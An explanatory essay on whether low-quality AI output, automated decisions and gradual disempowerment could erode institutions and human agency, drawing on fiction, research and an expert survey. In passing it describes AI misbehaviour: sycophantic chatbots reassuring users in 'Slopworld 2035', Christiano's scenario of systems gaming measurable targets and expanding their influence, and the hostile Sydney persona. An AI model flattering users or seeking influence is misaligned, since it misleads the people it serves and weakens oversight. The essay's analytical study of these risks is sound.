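# Can Mediocre AI Destabilise Society? Low-Quality Output, Automated Decisions and the Loss of Human Agency

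## The argument that poor AI is dangerous enough

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe begin with a system that escapes human control because it is cleverer than people. A smaller group of writers argues that AI can do serious harm while it is still mediocre, if enough people publish its output unread and let it make decisions that nobody checks. The harm they describe is to institutions and to human agency. Institutions are lasting sets of roles and rules, such as a court, a regulator or scientific peer review, whose decisions people accept as legitimate. Agency is people's practical ability to form their own judgements, act on them, and contest or reverse decisions that affect them.

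*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Some come from people who use AI to do harm, some come from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the rest are systemic. Systemic risks arise from the way AI spreads through an economy or a state, and they can occur without any single system behaving badly. The paper's examples are epistemic erosion (people can no longer tell what is true), the concentration of power, and enfeeblement (people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves). The argument about mediocre AI also concerns systemic risk. It is hard to test because many actors share the responsibility and there is rarely one moment at which things go wrong.

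### A story that starts with bad architecture

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published the most direct statement of the argument in 2025, in *Slopworld 2035*, a science fiction story with a long commentary.

In the story, the corporation Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. A property developer, Thom Bradley, tells the bot what sort of apartment block he wants and watches a nearly photographic 3D model take shape. He likes the bot because it never argues with him. The system is not very intelligent. A language model turns Thom's wishes into a list of specifications, and a conventional program fits ready-made rooms to the list. When a customer gets frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over from the bot. At the end, the one remaining architect swaps in cheaper materials.

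The building is terrible. Its basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and there is no boiler room. The windows let in so much summer heat that cooling bills soar, and black mould grows because the ventilation suits a drier climate. Thom still makes more money than he would have with real architects, because Vastum sells at a loss and its investors cover the difference. His tenants live with the mould because a housing shortage leaves them little choice.

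Ordinary people cannot tell Vastum's designs from an architect's, and one blogger shows that the average person prefers Vastum's. The cheaper service therefore wins, and other companies try the same in medicine, therapy and education. When the fired architects protest, they are publicly called Luddites who want their jobs back. When academics point out that AI-planned cities have worse traffic, the technology companies, which by now control most of the media, start a campaign against experts in general. Scientific journals accept AI-written papers, and politicians cut university grants.

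Soon a handful of real experts are constantly fixing mistakes, and the AI systems get worse because they have fewer experts to learn from. Nine in ten air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and planes crash. Blackouts become common once the electricity specialists are gone. A Vastum employee then takes charge of reforming the US military and has an AI early-warning system built and connected to the nuclear launch system. It has passed its safety benchmarks and over a million hours of simulation, and an AI code checker has found no errors in it. The chief executive has also asked a chatbot ten times whether the plan is a good idea. A few months later the system mistakes some escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

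That last step is an extreme case of an automated decision, which is a decision about a person or policy that software makes, or that an official adopts from software with little checking. The chief executive's ten questions are a case of over-reliance, which means trusting an AI system more than its accuracy warrants.

Over-reliance has its own research literature. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as something people do and distinguishes it from trust, which is something they feel. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot over-relies on it even if he distrusts chatbots; he may simply be short of time. The paper also explains why language models encourage over-reliance, and the explanation fits Thom's cheerful bot well. The models state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones,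 and they tend to agree with the user, so readers mistake polish for reliability.

Evidence from outside fiction comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who reviewed 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms. They counted a case as over-reliance only when three language models all labelled it that way. Between 2015 and 2025 the yearly number of such cases grew as AI came into wider use, but their share of all incidents did not rise in the same way. This supports the view that over-reliance is a regular part of how AI goes wrong more strongly than the view that people are becoming more gullible. A catalogue of reported incidents will also miss errors that nobody noticed.

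### How likely the story is

In the commentary, titotal calls his scenario very unlikely. AI would have to be better than it was in 2025, and people would have to welcome it far more warmly than they did. He expects the public, which already distrusts technology companies, to force through regulations that would make many of the replacements illegal. The story therefore depends on a shift to oligarchy, in which a few very rich people own the media and have enough friends in both parties to ignore the voters. He thinks the United States is moving in that direction, but not strongly enough for the scenario to happen.

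He is even more sceptical of the usual scenarios, in which a superintelligent machine takes over, and he claims three advantages for his own:

- It needs much less capability. The AI only has to be good enough to fool people.
- It does not depend on misaligned AI, that is, on a system with the wrong goals. A friendly machine can get people killed by doing an incompetent job.
- It holds at any level of ability, as long as people's trust in AI grows faster than what AI can do.

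The argument is right that AI need not be very capable to be dangerous, but its story depends on people acting foolishly at every step, even when the planes crash. Suppose the story has six links: the bot replaces the architects, buyers miss the difference, the cheap service wins, experts lose their standing, the survivors cannot keep up, and the warning system fails. If each link has a 50% chance of holding once the one before it has held, the whole chain has a probability of about 1.6%. The 50% figure is only illustrative, but a story can be improbable as a whole even when each step is plausible.

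titotal overstates his case a little on alignment. No AI in the story schemes against people, but the plot relies quite heavily on AI that flatters them. Vastum's bot cannot tell a customer his idea is bad, and a chatbot reassures the chief executive about the launch system ten times. Many alignment researchers would consider a system misaligned if it tells users what they want to hear.

The third advantage matters most because it applies to every step in the scenario and does not depend on the war at the end. Tenants with mould in their walls have suffered harm whether or not a war follows. It is more useful to ask how many of the early steps in *Slopworld 2035* are already happening.

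### Slop, and the effort that used to keep it out

The title refers to slop, a word with several meanings. Merriam-Webster made it its 2025 word of the year and, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop* (2025), defines it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. Low quality is partly a matter of taste, though. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop". Users complained about bodies that merge into one another, misspelt signs and plots that make no sense, but some insisted that good AI content exists and should not be called slop.

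A narrower definition of slop is more useful for studying institutions. It covers AI-generated content produced in bulk with little care for whether it is true or useful. Accurate AI output does not count as slop under this definition, even in large quantities.

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) defend slop in *Why Slop Matters*. They say it typically looks competent but has little substance, takes very little effort compared with making the same thing without AI, and can be mass-produced. They argue that it keeps spreading because people want more content than humans can supply, including a great deal that interests too few people to pay for a human author. Viewing figures partly support this argument. Li and Banks mention an AI-made video with 186.5 million views about a poor ginger cat whose sweetheart betrays him for a rich white one.

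This is a reasonable defence of entertainment, but a much weaker one of slop sent to institutions. Someone who dislikes the cat can scroll on, whereas an editor, a clerk or a referee has to look at a submission before rejecting it. The effort of writing used to give institutions some protection that nobody had to design or pay for. It limited how many submissions they received and showed that the sender was serious.

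The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which pays its authors and accepts stories from anyone, was an early example of what happens without the filter. Until late 2022 its main nuisance was plagiarism, which was rare and easy to spot. Then ChatGPT appeared, and people who sell advice on making quick money put the magazine on their lists. The editor, Neil Clarke, reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023, in the AI Incident Database's copy) that 38% of the submissions in February 2023 were spam that led to bans. On 20 February more than 50 submissions came in before noon, and he closed the magazine to new work. Clarke said in NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) that the magazine had by then received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, which were very poor.

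The magazine closed to submissions because the number of these stories was growing faster than Clarke could manage, not because they were poor. He found it simple to reject and ban them one at a time. He feared that the obvious remedies, such as accepting work only from known authors or blocking whole regions, would shut out new and foreign writers.

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 and has recovered. Clarke (2026) reported in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* that the magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, not counting the AI-generated ones that led to bans. An automated check, whose workings he keeps secret, now moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he reads himself. He bans an author only when he is certain, and some stories that the check wrongly set aside were later published. The system has kept working through floods of submissions much worse than the first.

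However, Clarke says it takes a substantial amount of extra work, and the time spent has interrupted the magazine's plans to accept stories in other languages. Total submissions and suspicious submissions each rose by about 130 a month in 2025, so suspicious stories account for roughly all the growth. None of those stories reached the second round of reading. Partly generated stories are also replacing the wholly generated ones of 2023, and they are harder to be sure about.

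*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) finds the same pattern beyond Clarkesworld, a small magazine, in letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, court filings, research papers, open-source software and job applications. Each of these systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions, and the people who receive them can no longer keep up. Many institutions respond with AI of their own, which starts an arms race that Schneier and Sanders do not expect the institutions to win outright.

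Schneier and Sanders do not simply regret the loss of the old filter, and they are right that it was never fair. Rich people could always hire someone to write for them, and scientists who were not native speakers of English had to pay for help that AI now gives to everyone. Their main concern is who gains power. A citizen gains some when she uses AI to describe her own experience to her representative, but a lobbyist who uses it for astroturfing, a paid campaign disguised as the spontaneous opinion of many citizens, reduces everyone else's power.

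Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how much information the effort carried on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small programming jobs and freelancers send in a short written proposal with a price. Before language models, a proposal that closely fitted the job was evidence of the worker's ability, because abler workers found it easier to write one and so put in more effort. A proposal one standard deviation better fitted to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted proposal fell sharply, and such proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job.

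Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect by building a model of the earlier market and removing the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group lost nothing, because lower pay made up for weaker workers, so the more able freelancers bore most of the loss. The simulation covers only one website, and the market in it still largely worked, with total gains to workers and employers falling by only 1%.

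Other evidence on hiring points the same way but is milder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how people acquire skills, cites a finding that employers' screening became 4 to 9% less accurate when applicants had ChatGPT. It also cites a field experiment in which an older writing aid that does not generate text got jobseekers more work at better pay, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. This suggests that help with writing does no harm as long as applicants still have to supply the content themselves.

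### AI did not stay mediocre

In *Slopworld 2035*, AI progress is slow outside a few fields with plentiful data, but companies replace experts anyway because their investors are getting impatient. In the commentary, titotal accepted that AI might improve in several areas, including coding. But he took the poor results of early 2025 language models on the USA mathematical olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a sign that they relied on shortcuts.

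Less than two years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

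AI is progressing at the same pace in software. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their January prediction for the year-end figure already looked clearly too low by early March.

So the best models of late 2026 are not mediocre, and the part of the argument that needs them to stay mediocre has failed. Some of the story's disasters also become less plausible. A capable model would probably include the boiler room, and if blunders become rarer, they need not accumulate until the economy collapses. But people can also lose their place in an institution to a machine that works. A company with a good bot could replace its architects without having to pretend, as Vastum did, that the bot could do their job. *Gradual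 Disempowerment* addresses this concern.

The claim that survives is that people trust AI more than its ability warrants, which can remain a problem even as AI improves. Suppose an office takes 1,000 decisions with software that is wrong 5% of the time. Staff catch 45 of the 50 errors, so five bad decisions get through. The office then buys software that is wrong only 1% of the time, and the staff stop checking. All ten errors now get through, so the public faces twice as many bad decisions as it did with the worse software.

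The Riemann proof is a good example of trust that does not exceed ability. A separate program could check every line, so nobody had to take Claude's word for it. No such checker exists for apartment blocks, benefit claims or missile warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a general-purpose model can give an illusion of competence at everything, and a famous proof can only strengthen that illusion. It may also extend to products that have little in common with the best models. Vastum's customers, for example, could not tell that its bot was mostly an old-fashioned algorithm with a friendly tone.

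### Three claims in one

*Slopworld 2035* runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that poor output degrades institutions. This can happen only if institutions accept the output, as when a court cites an invented case or a journal prints a worthless paper. Clarkesworld is evidence against the claim, at least for a small institution with a stubborn editor, because it kept rejecting bad stories throughout. Cases where false or empty material got past the people whose job was to stop it, and made decisions worse, would support the claim.

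Another argument is that the volume of output can overload institutions even when the output is good. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into something a person could read, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof is correct, so it is not slop in the narrower sense, but no referee will get through it. If volume is the problem, better AI will not help by itself and may make things worse, because an editor can reject a terrible story in a minute but needs much longer for a decent one. Evidence of overload would include queues, closures, exhausted staff and whatever the institution gave up to cope.

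The remaining claim is that unchecked automated decisions take away people's agency and shift power to whoever runs the software. This doesn't require a flood of low-quality output or a bad model. One formula is enough if an official applies it to enough people and nobody can get an answer from him. Accuracy matters less for this claim than whether the people affected could find out how the decision was made, object to it and get it reversed. Thom made money while his tenants could do none of these things.

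## Gradual disempowerment: what happens when institutions stop needing people

Vastum's business depended on customers who could not tell a good building from a bad one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that remains even when the machine is better than the architect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. This could happen just because companies, governments and ordinary people keep choosing the cheaper or better option, even if nobody is fooled and no AI system plots against its makers. They think the loss could be permanent and even end in human extinction.

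### The six claims

Writers on AI usually speak of alignment as a property of a machine. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies. An economy or a state is aligned, in their sense, to the degree that it gives people what they want, which does not make it fair. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and similar systems are fairly well aligned with human wishes today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
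2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and the systems also cannot function without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
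5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end they may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mainly on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues use the term explicit control for deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry one dislikes. People exert implicit control without intending to. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and a company that wants sales has a reason to find out what people like. The researchers say implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

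The two kinds are connected. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages. Voting is the main exception, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. It therefore matters a lot whether votes can protect people who have lost all other leverage.

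### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues start from two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The two percentages can't be added together, because the first measures who buys the output and the second measures who is paid to produce it. Together they describe an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too.

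Earlier machines left this circle intact because they made workers more productive, or took over one narrow task and left people to do something harder. A calculator does the sum, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If an AI system can decide that as well, the displaced worker has much less other work to move to. Once employers pay for AI instead of human labour, households lose the income that made companies care about their tastes.

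Employers would have several reasons to switch to AI, the strongest being competition. A firm whose managers check every decision is slower than a rival whose managers don't, and if the AI decides well, the careful firm loses customers. Its managers may therefore make the change even if they dislike it. AI is also easier to expand, because a human expert takes years to train, while a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers can handle. Employers must also by law provide human workers with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but they have almost no comparable duties when they use a machine.

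Society can also lose human expertise before AI is able to replace it. Suppose a nineteen-year-old expects AI to translate contracts well by the time she graduates. She won't study legal translation, and a law firm that expects the same won't train her. Ten years later there are few good human translators, and clients need the AI even if it is worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Unlike deskilling, where people lose an ability because a machine now does the task, anticipatory disinvestment means they never acquire it. It is also the part of their argument that would hold even if the AI were mediocre, because it depends on how good people expect AI to become.

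Wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse while some tasks still require humans. Workers in the early years could reasonably take their rising pay as evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

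In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The first can lead to the second. Suppose households receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. The economy then grows twentyfold, to 2,000 units, while household income doubles to 120. Households are twice as rich as before, but they receive only 6% of the total. If data centre owners bid up the price of electricity threefold, a household that doubles its spending on electricity gets a third less than it used to. Land and raw materials could also become harder to afford, while entertainment might be almost free.

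Labour's share of income is the obvious number to watch, but statisticians measure it in more than one way. The 60% figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour. A narrower measure counts only the pay and benefits of people with an employer, so it leaves out what a self-employed plumber earns.

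The narrower share is lower even when nothing has changed for workers, so the gap between it and the 60% doesn't show that they have lost ground. It is sometimes given as a share of gross domestic income instead of GDP. This matters less, because GDP adds up spending on what the economy produces, gross domestic income adds up the incomes from producing it, and the two should match apart from measurement error. It is more useful to compare different years of the same series. Even then, labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as large firms gaining market power, and a fall of a few points would be far smaller than the collapse that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

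### Culture

The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as things that compete and spread, somewhat as genes do. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them. A useful recipe spread because it fed the people who knew it. A destructive ideology could do terrible harm, but the harm was limited because a community it ruined tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideology declined with it.

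AI could weaken that limit. If programs write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, an idea can flourish because it suits the programs. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became available for training later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar personality in an unrelated model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

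Societies have slowly learned to cope with spam and addictive social media, a process Kulveit and colleagues compare to the growth of antibodies. They also worry that persuasive propaganda bots and charming artificial partners could arrive faster than people learn to handle them. Artificial partners are attractive because a chatbot can supply more patience and affection than most people get from their friends.

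"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the Indigenous cultures of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. In some respects these cultures are livelier than ever, with new art and stronger ties between nations, but they have little say in the states around them. Human culture might thrive in the same way while most of what shapes people's beliefs comes from elsewhere. The cultural part of the argument is the weakest because it is hard to say what evidence would confirm it or rule it out.

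### The state

Governments have traditionally needed taxes, labour and soldiers from their populations. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. A ruler who wants a motivated army or an educated workforce has to offer something in return. Even a dictatorship needs people to serve as police, and they can refuse an order or join a coup.

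The effect on taxes is the easiest to work through. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, with 80 billion coming from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. A proposed school programme would cost 5 billion a year and in time raise people's earnings by 10%. Revenue from wage earners would then rise by 8 billion a year, 3 billion more than the programme costs, so the finance minister would have a financial reason to approve it even without caring about children.

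Now suppose AI does most of the work. The government still raises 100 billion, but 90 billion comes from taxes on AI profits and 10 billion from wage earners. The same programme brings in 1 billion and costs 5 billion. Voters may still want it, and the minister may be kind, but the government now has a financial reason to refuse because it would lose 4 billion.

Protest loses force in the same way. A general strike that stops all wages for a month would cost the first government nearly 7 billion in revenue and the second less than 1 billion. The second government could lose 90 billion if the AI companies moved abroad, so it would probably give more weight to their threats to leave than to the strikers' demands.

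Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, are a precedent for governments that depend less on their people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments can be more independent of their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics, while the rulers buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The precedent is not conclusive, however. Norway was already a democracy when it began receiving large oil revenues in the 1970s, and it remains one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in how they are funded. But Norway also taxes wages heavily and still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. A state that had automated these jobs as well would be a harder test of whether good institutions can survive.

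The army and police matter because they are the last check on a government. Soldiers may refuse to fire on the population because they come from it, and machines that replaced them would not have that reason to refuse. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it starts. The change would be less visible in the courts and ministries. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what their rights are, and a politician may sign legislation that no human has fully understood.

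Officials would have defensible reasons for all of this. Automated administration is cheaper and more consistent, and it avoids bribery. A country that refuses it may also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it could reduce crime and improve public services. People would still vote, and the problem would become apparent only when they wanted something the government had no other reason to give them.

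### How each system weakens the others

The three systems can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections carry bad influence as easily as good. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry with a much larger share of national income could do the same on a larger scale, and the policies it won would make it even richer.

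Repairs can also backfire, because each one moves the burden onto another system that is itself under strain. If wages disappear and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI, people depend on the government for their income, which reverses the economic leverage citizens once had over the state. If the government regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would guard against that, but it would leave policy more exposed to whatever is manipulating the voters.

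### Earlier versions, and the difference from mediocre AI

An earlier version of the idea appears in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), where the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than safety, and an AI system told to lower the number might do so by discouraging reports. Christiano also feared that training could produce systems that tend to expand their own influence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later distinguished decisive risks, in which AI causes a catastrophe in a single event, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, many smaller harms slowly weaken political and economic life until a shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

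Kulveit and colleagues also explain why society would fail to correct itself. Strikes, tax revolts and disobedient soldiers used to force corrections, but they depended on institutions needing people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also differs here from the argument about mediocre AI. In *Slopworld 2035*, AI does its work badly and people trust it too much. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outcompete people, so that each decision to hand over work to it is sensible. Progress in AI therefore weakens the idea that it will stay mediocre and makes the premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* easier to believe.

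The remedies differ as well. A competent inspector could have saved Vastum's tenants from the mould, but no inspector can help someone whose benefit claim a program has correctly refused under rules that nobody had any reason to make generous. People can also think clearly and still have no influence, so the problem is not mainly one of personal judgement, which a study of disempowerment in conversations with the chatbot Claude examined.

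### Could people stay powerful by owning the machines?

The most common objection is that humans will own the AI. On this view, shareholders will collect the profits and governments will tax them, so everyone can live on the proceeds even if labour's share of income falls to zero.

Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on private ownership to protect people from disempowerment, citing the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because new fortunes grew faster than old ones. But many landed families remained very comfortable for generations, so the example supports relative disempowerment and is little evidence of absolute disempowerment. It also concerns people who already owned a great deal. For the many who own almost nothing, the more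 serious point is that property rights depend on courts and police to enforce them.

The argument about shifted burdens also applies to taxation. Redistribution might still work, but people would depend on the state's goodwill just when the state needed them least. It is therefore important to set up such a scheme early, while citizens still have leverage, and to make it hard to repeal.

Kulveit describes a "shell game" in conversations about gradual disempowerment, in which people answer a worry about one part of society by relying on another. They say the state will redistribute wealth if people lose their economic power. Asked why the state would do that, they say democratic values will make it. Asked what will keep those values in place once machines shape the culture, they point to some economic or political measure.

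This is a good criticism of anyone who examines only one system, but it doesn't prove that none of them will protect people. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to do so. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.8%. If a single cause determines whether all three happen, it is 20%. Kulveit's case depends on reality being much closer to the second scenario, and he has a plausible common cause, since all three systems would need people less. How strongly that links the failures is unknown.

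### Would the machines have to cooperate?

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the paper on his blog in 2025. He doubted that humans were ever in control of their societies. He also expected there to be many rival AI systems with many owners, and saw no reason why those systems would band together against people. He noted that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on that person. Cowen thought lasting checks and balances were far more likely.

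Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment requires no collusion. Companies compete for customers and states compete for security, and this competition pushes each of them to use fewer people. They compare humans in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm. Competition between farms does not make the cattle better off. Checks and balances protect people whom at least one of the competing institutions needs or fears.

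Cowen's observation about the lone individual is harder to dismiss. Most societies look after many people who produce nothing, including the very old and the severely disabled. One can reply that these people have working relatives who vote, and that everyone expects to be old one day. Still, this care shows that people have reasons other than usefulness to treat one another decently, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about those reasons.

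### Would it happen slowly enough to control?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Once a new ability exists in the laboratory, somebody has to turn it into a product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and engineers already have many ways to keep powerful machines within bounds.

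Slow AI progress would not refute the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which does not depend on rapid change, but it would help a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that change will come faster than regulation and cultural defences can develop, and slower progress would give both more time.

Their deeper disagreement is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether people can supervise AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people will keep supervising it when supervision is expensive and a competitor has dropped it. If supervision makes AI more valuable, firms will pay for it, and people will keep their wages and influence. If it only slows AI down, the law will have to require it, and companies will always have a reason to get around the law. Which of these happens probably varies by industry.

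The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy among the likely harms of AI, and say that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter more than catastrophic risks.

### Where are the protesters?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it odd that the people in these scenarios hardly react. He calls both Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat society as merely absorbing the effects of technology. He sees only feedback that makes matters worse in them, and none in which growing harm provokes a movement that reduces it.

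Jedlička draws on an old principle in sociology that people act on their understanding of a situation, and their actions then change it. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could be just as powerful. If people expect AI to make them redundant, they may organise against it long before it can. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. There would then be many possible futures besides gradual disempowerment, and some might be violent.

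He is right that Kulveit and colleagues give organised conflict little room, and a forecast without conflict is hard to reconcile with the history of industrialisation. But his claim that they leave no place for restraint is not quite fair, because they discuss compulsory human oversight, limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against overly independent systems. They expect most of these to be stopgaps, because a country that restrains AI gives up some wealth and power, and other countries may not follow. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

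Much of this depends on when people resist. A strike is a serious threat while a company cannot replace its workers, but ten years later the company may welcome the same strike because it saves wages. Jedlička's criticism largely succeeds if people resist early. But if each step is too small or too pleasant to fight over, they may have lost their leverage by the time they object. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing as an account of the incentives than as a prediction that people will follow them all the way.

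### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the best available survey, only partly answers how likely all this is. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

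One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency. This covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people feeling powerless or out of the habit of thinking for themselves. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Each of them divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

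Loss of human agency was not among the top five risks. Those five had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, and loss of human agency may have ranked just below them or far below. The panel estimated that each of the 24 risks would have at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took only sensible, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario. Loss of human agency was not one of them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

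That is lower than the danger from AI-enabled weapons, but it doesn't mean the panel rejected gradual disempowerment. The hypothesis is also about who holds power, and power centralisation was a separate item on the list, ranked fourth with an average severity of 3.47. The panel gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed (margin of error about 12% to 25%) and 11% with precautions. Saeri and colleagues mention the argument about states and economies that no longer need human labour when they discuss why that risk is so persistent.

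The survey's design probably lowers the rating for agency. It covers only five years, a short time for anything gradual, and as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, it is easier to imagine a cyberattack reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change. Other factors raise all the ratings. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and in earlier studies specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing risks than as estimates of how likely each one is.

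In written comments, one expert cited gradual disempowerment by name and gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions. Another chose it as a top concern because people would probably neglect it over the next five years, which might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

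## Whether AI undermines institutions by design, and what the courts show

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will one day no longer need people. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is already damaging institutions, even when it works as intended. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They revised the essay in June 2026, and readers have downloaded it more than 35,000 times.

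They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and habits that govern a field such as medicine, education or law. A hospital or court is an organisation that puts those norms into practice. People obey a court's rulings because they accept the way judges are supposed to reach them. That acceptance comes from many ordinary cases in which a judge gives reasons, a lawyer objects and a higher court sometimes overrules the judge.

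An institution in this sense needs a purpose, a hierarchy in which someone is responsible for each decision, and experts who train their successors. It must also be able to change. The March of Dimes, an American charity, for example, set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects once there was a vaccine. Its people had to notice that the old purpose was gone and agree on a new one.

Hartzog and Silbey reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool. They borrow the term affordance, a property of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others, as a mug's shape encourages people to lift it. They argue that AI encourages people to hand over their work, accept the answer and stop consulting one another. A very disciplined organisation might resist, but Hartzog and Silbey don't expect many to do so when money is short.

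### Expertise, decisions and isolation

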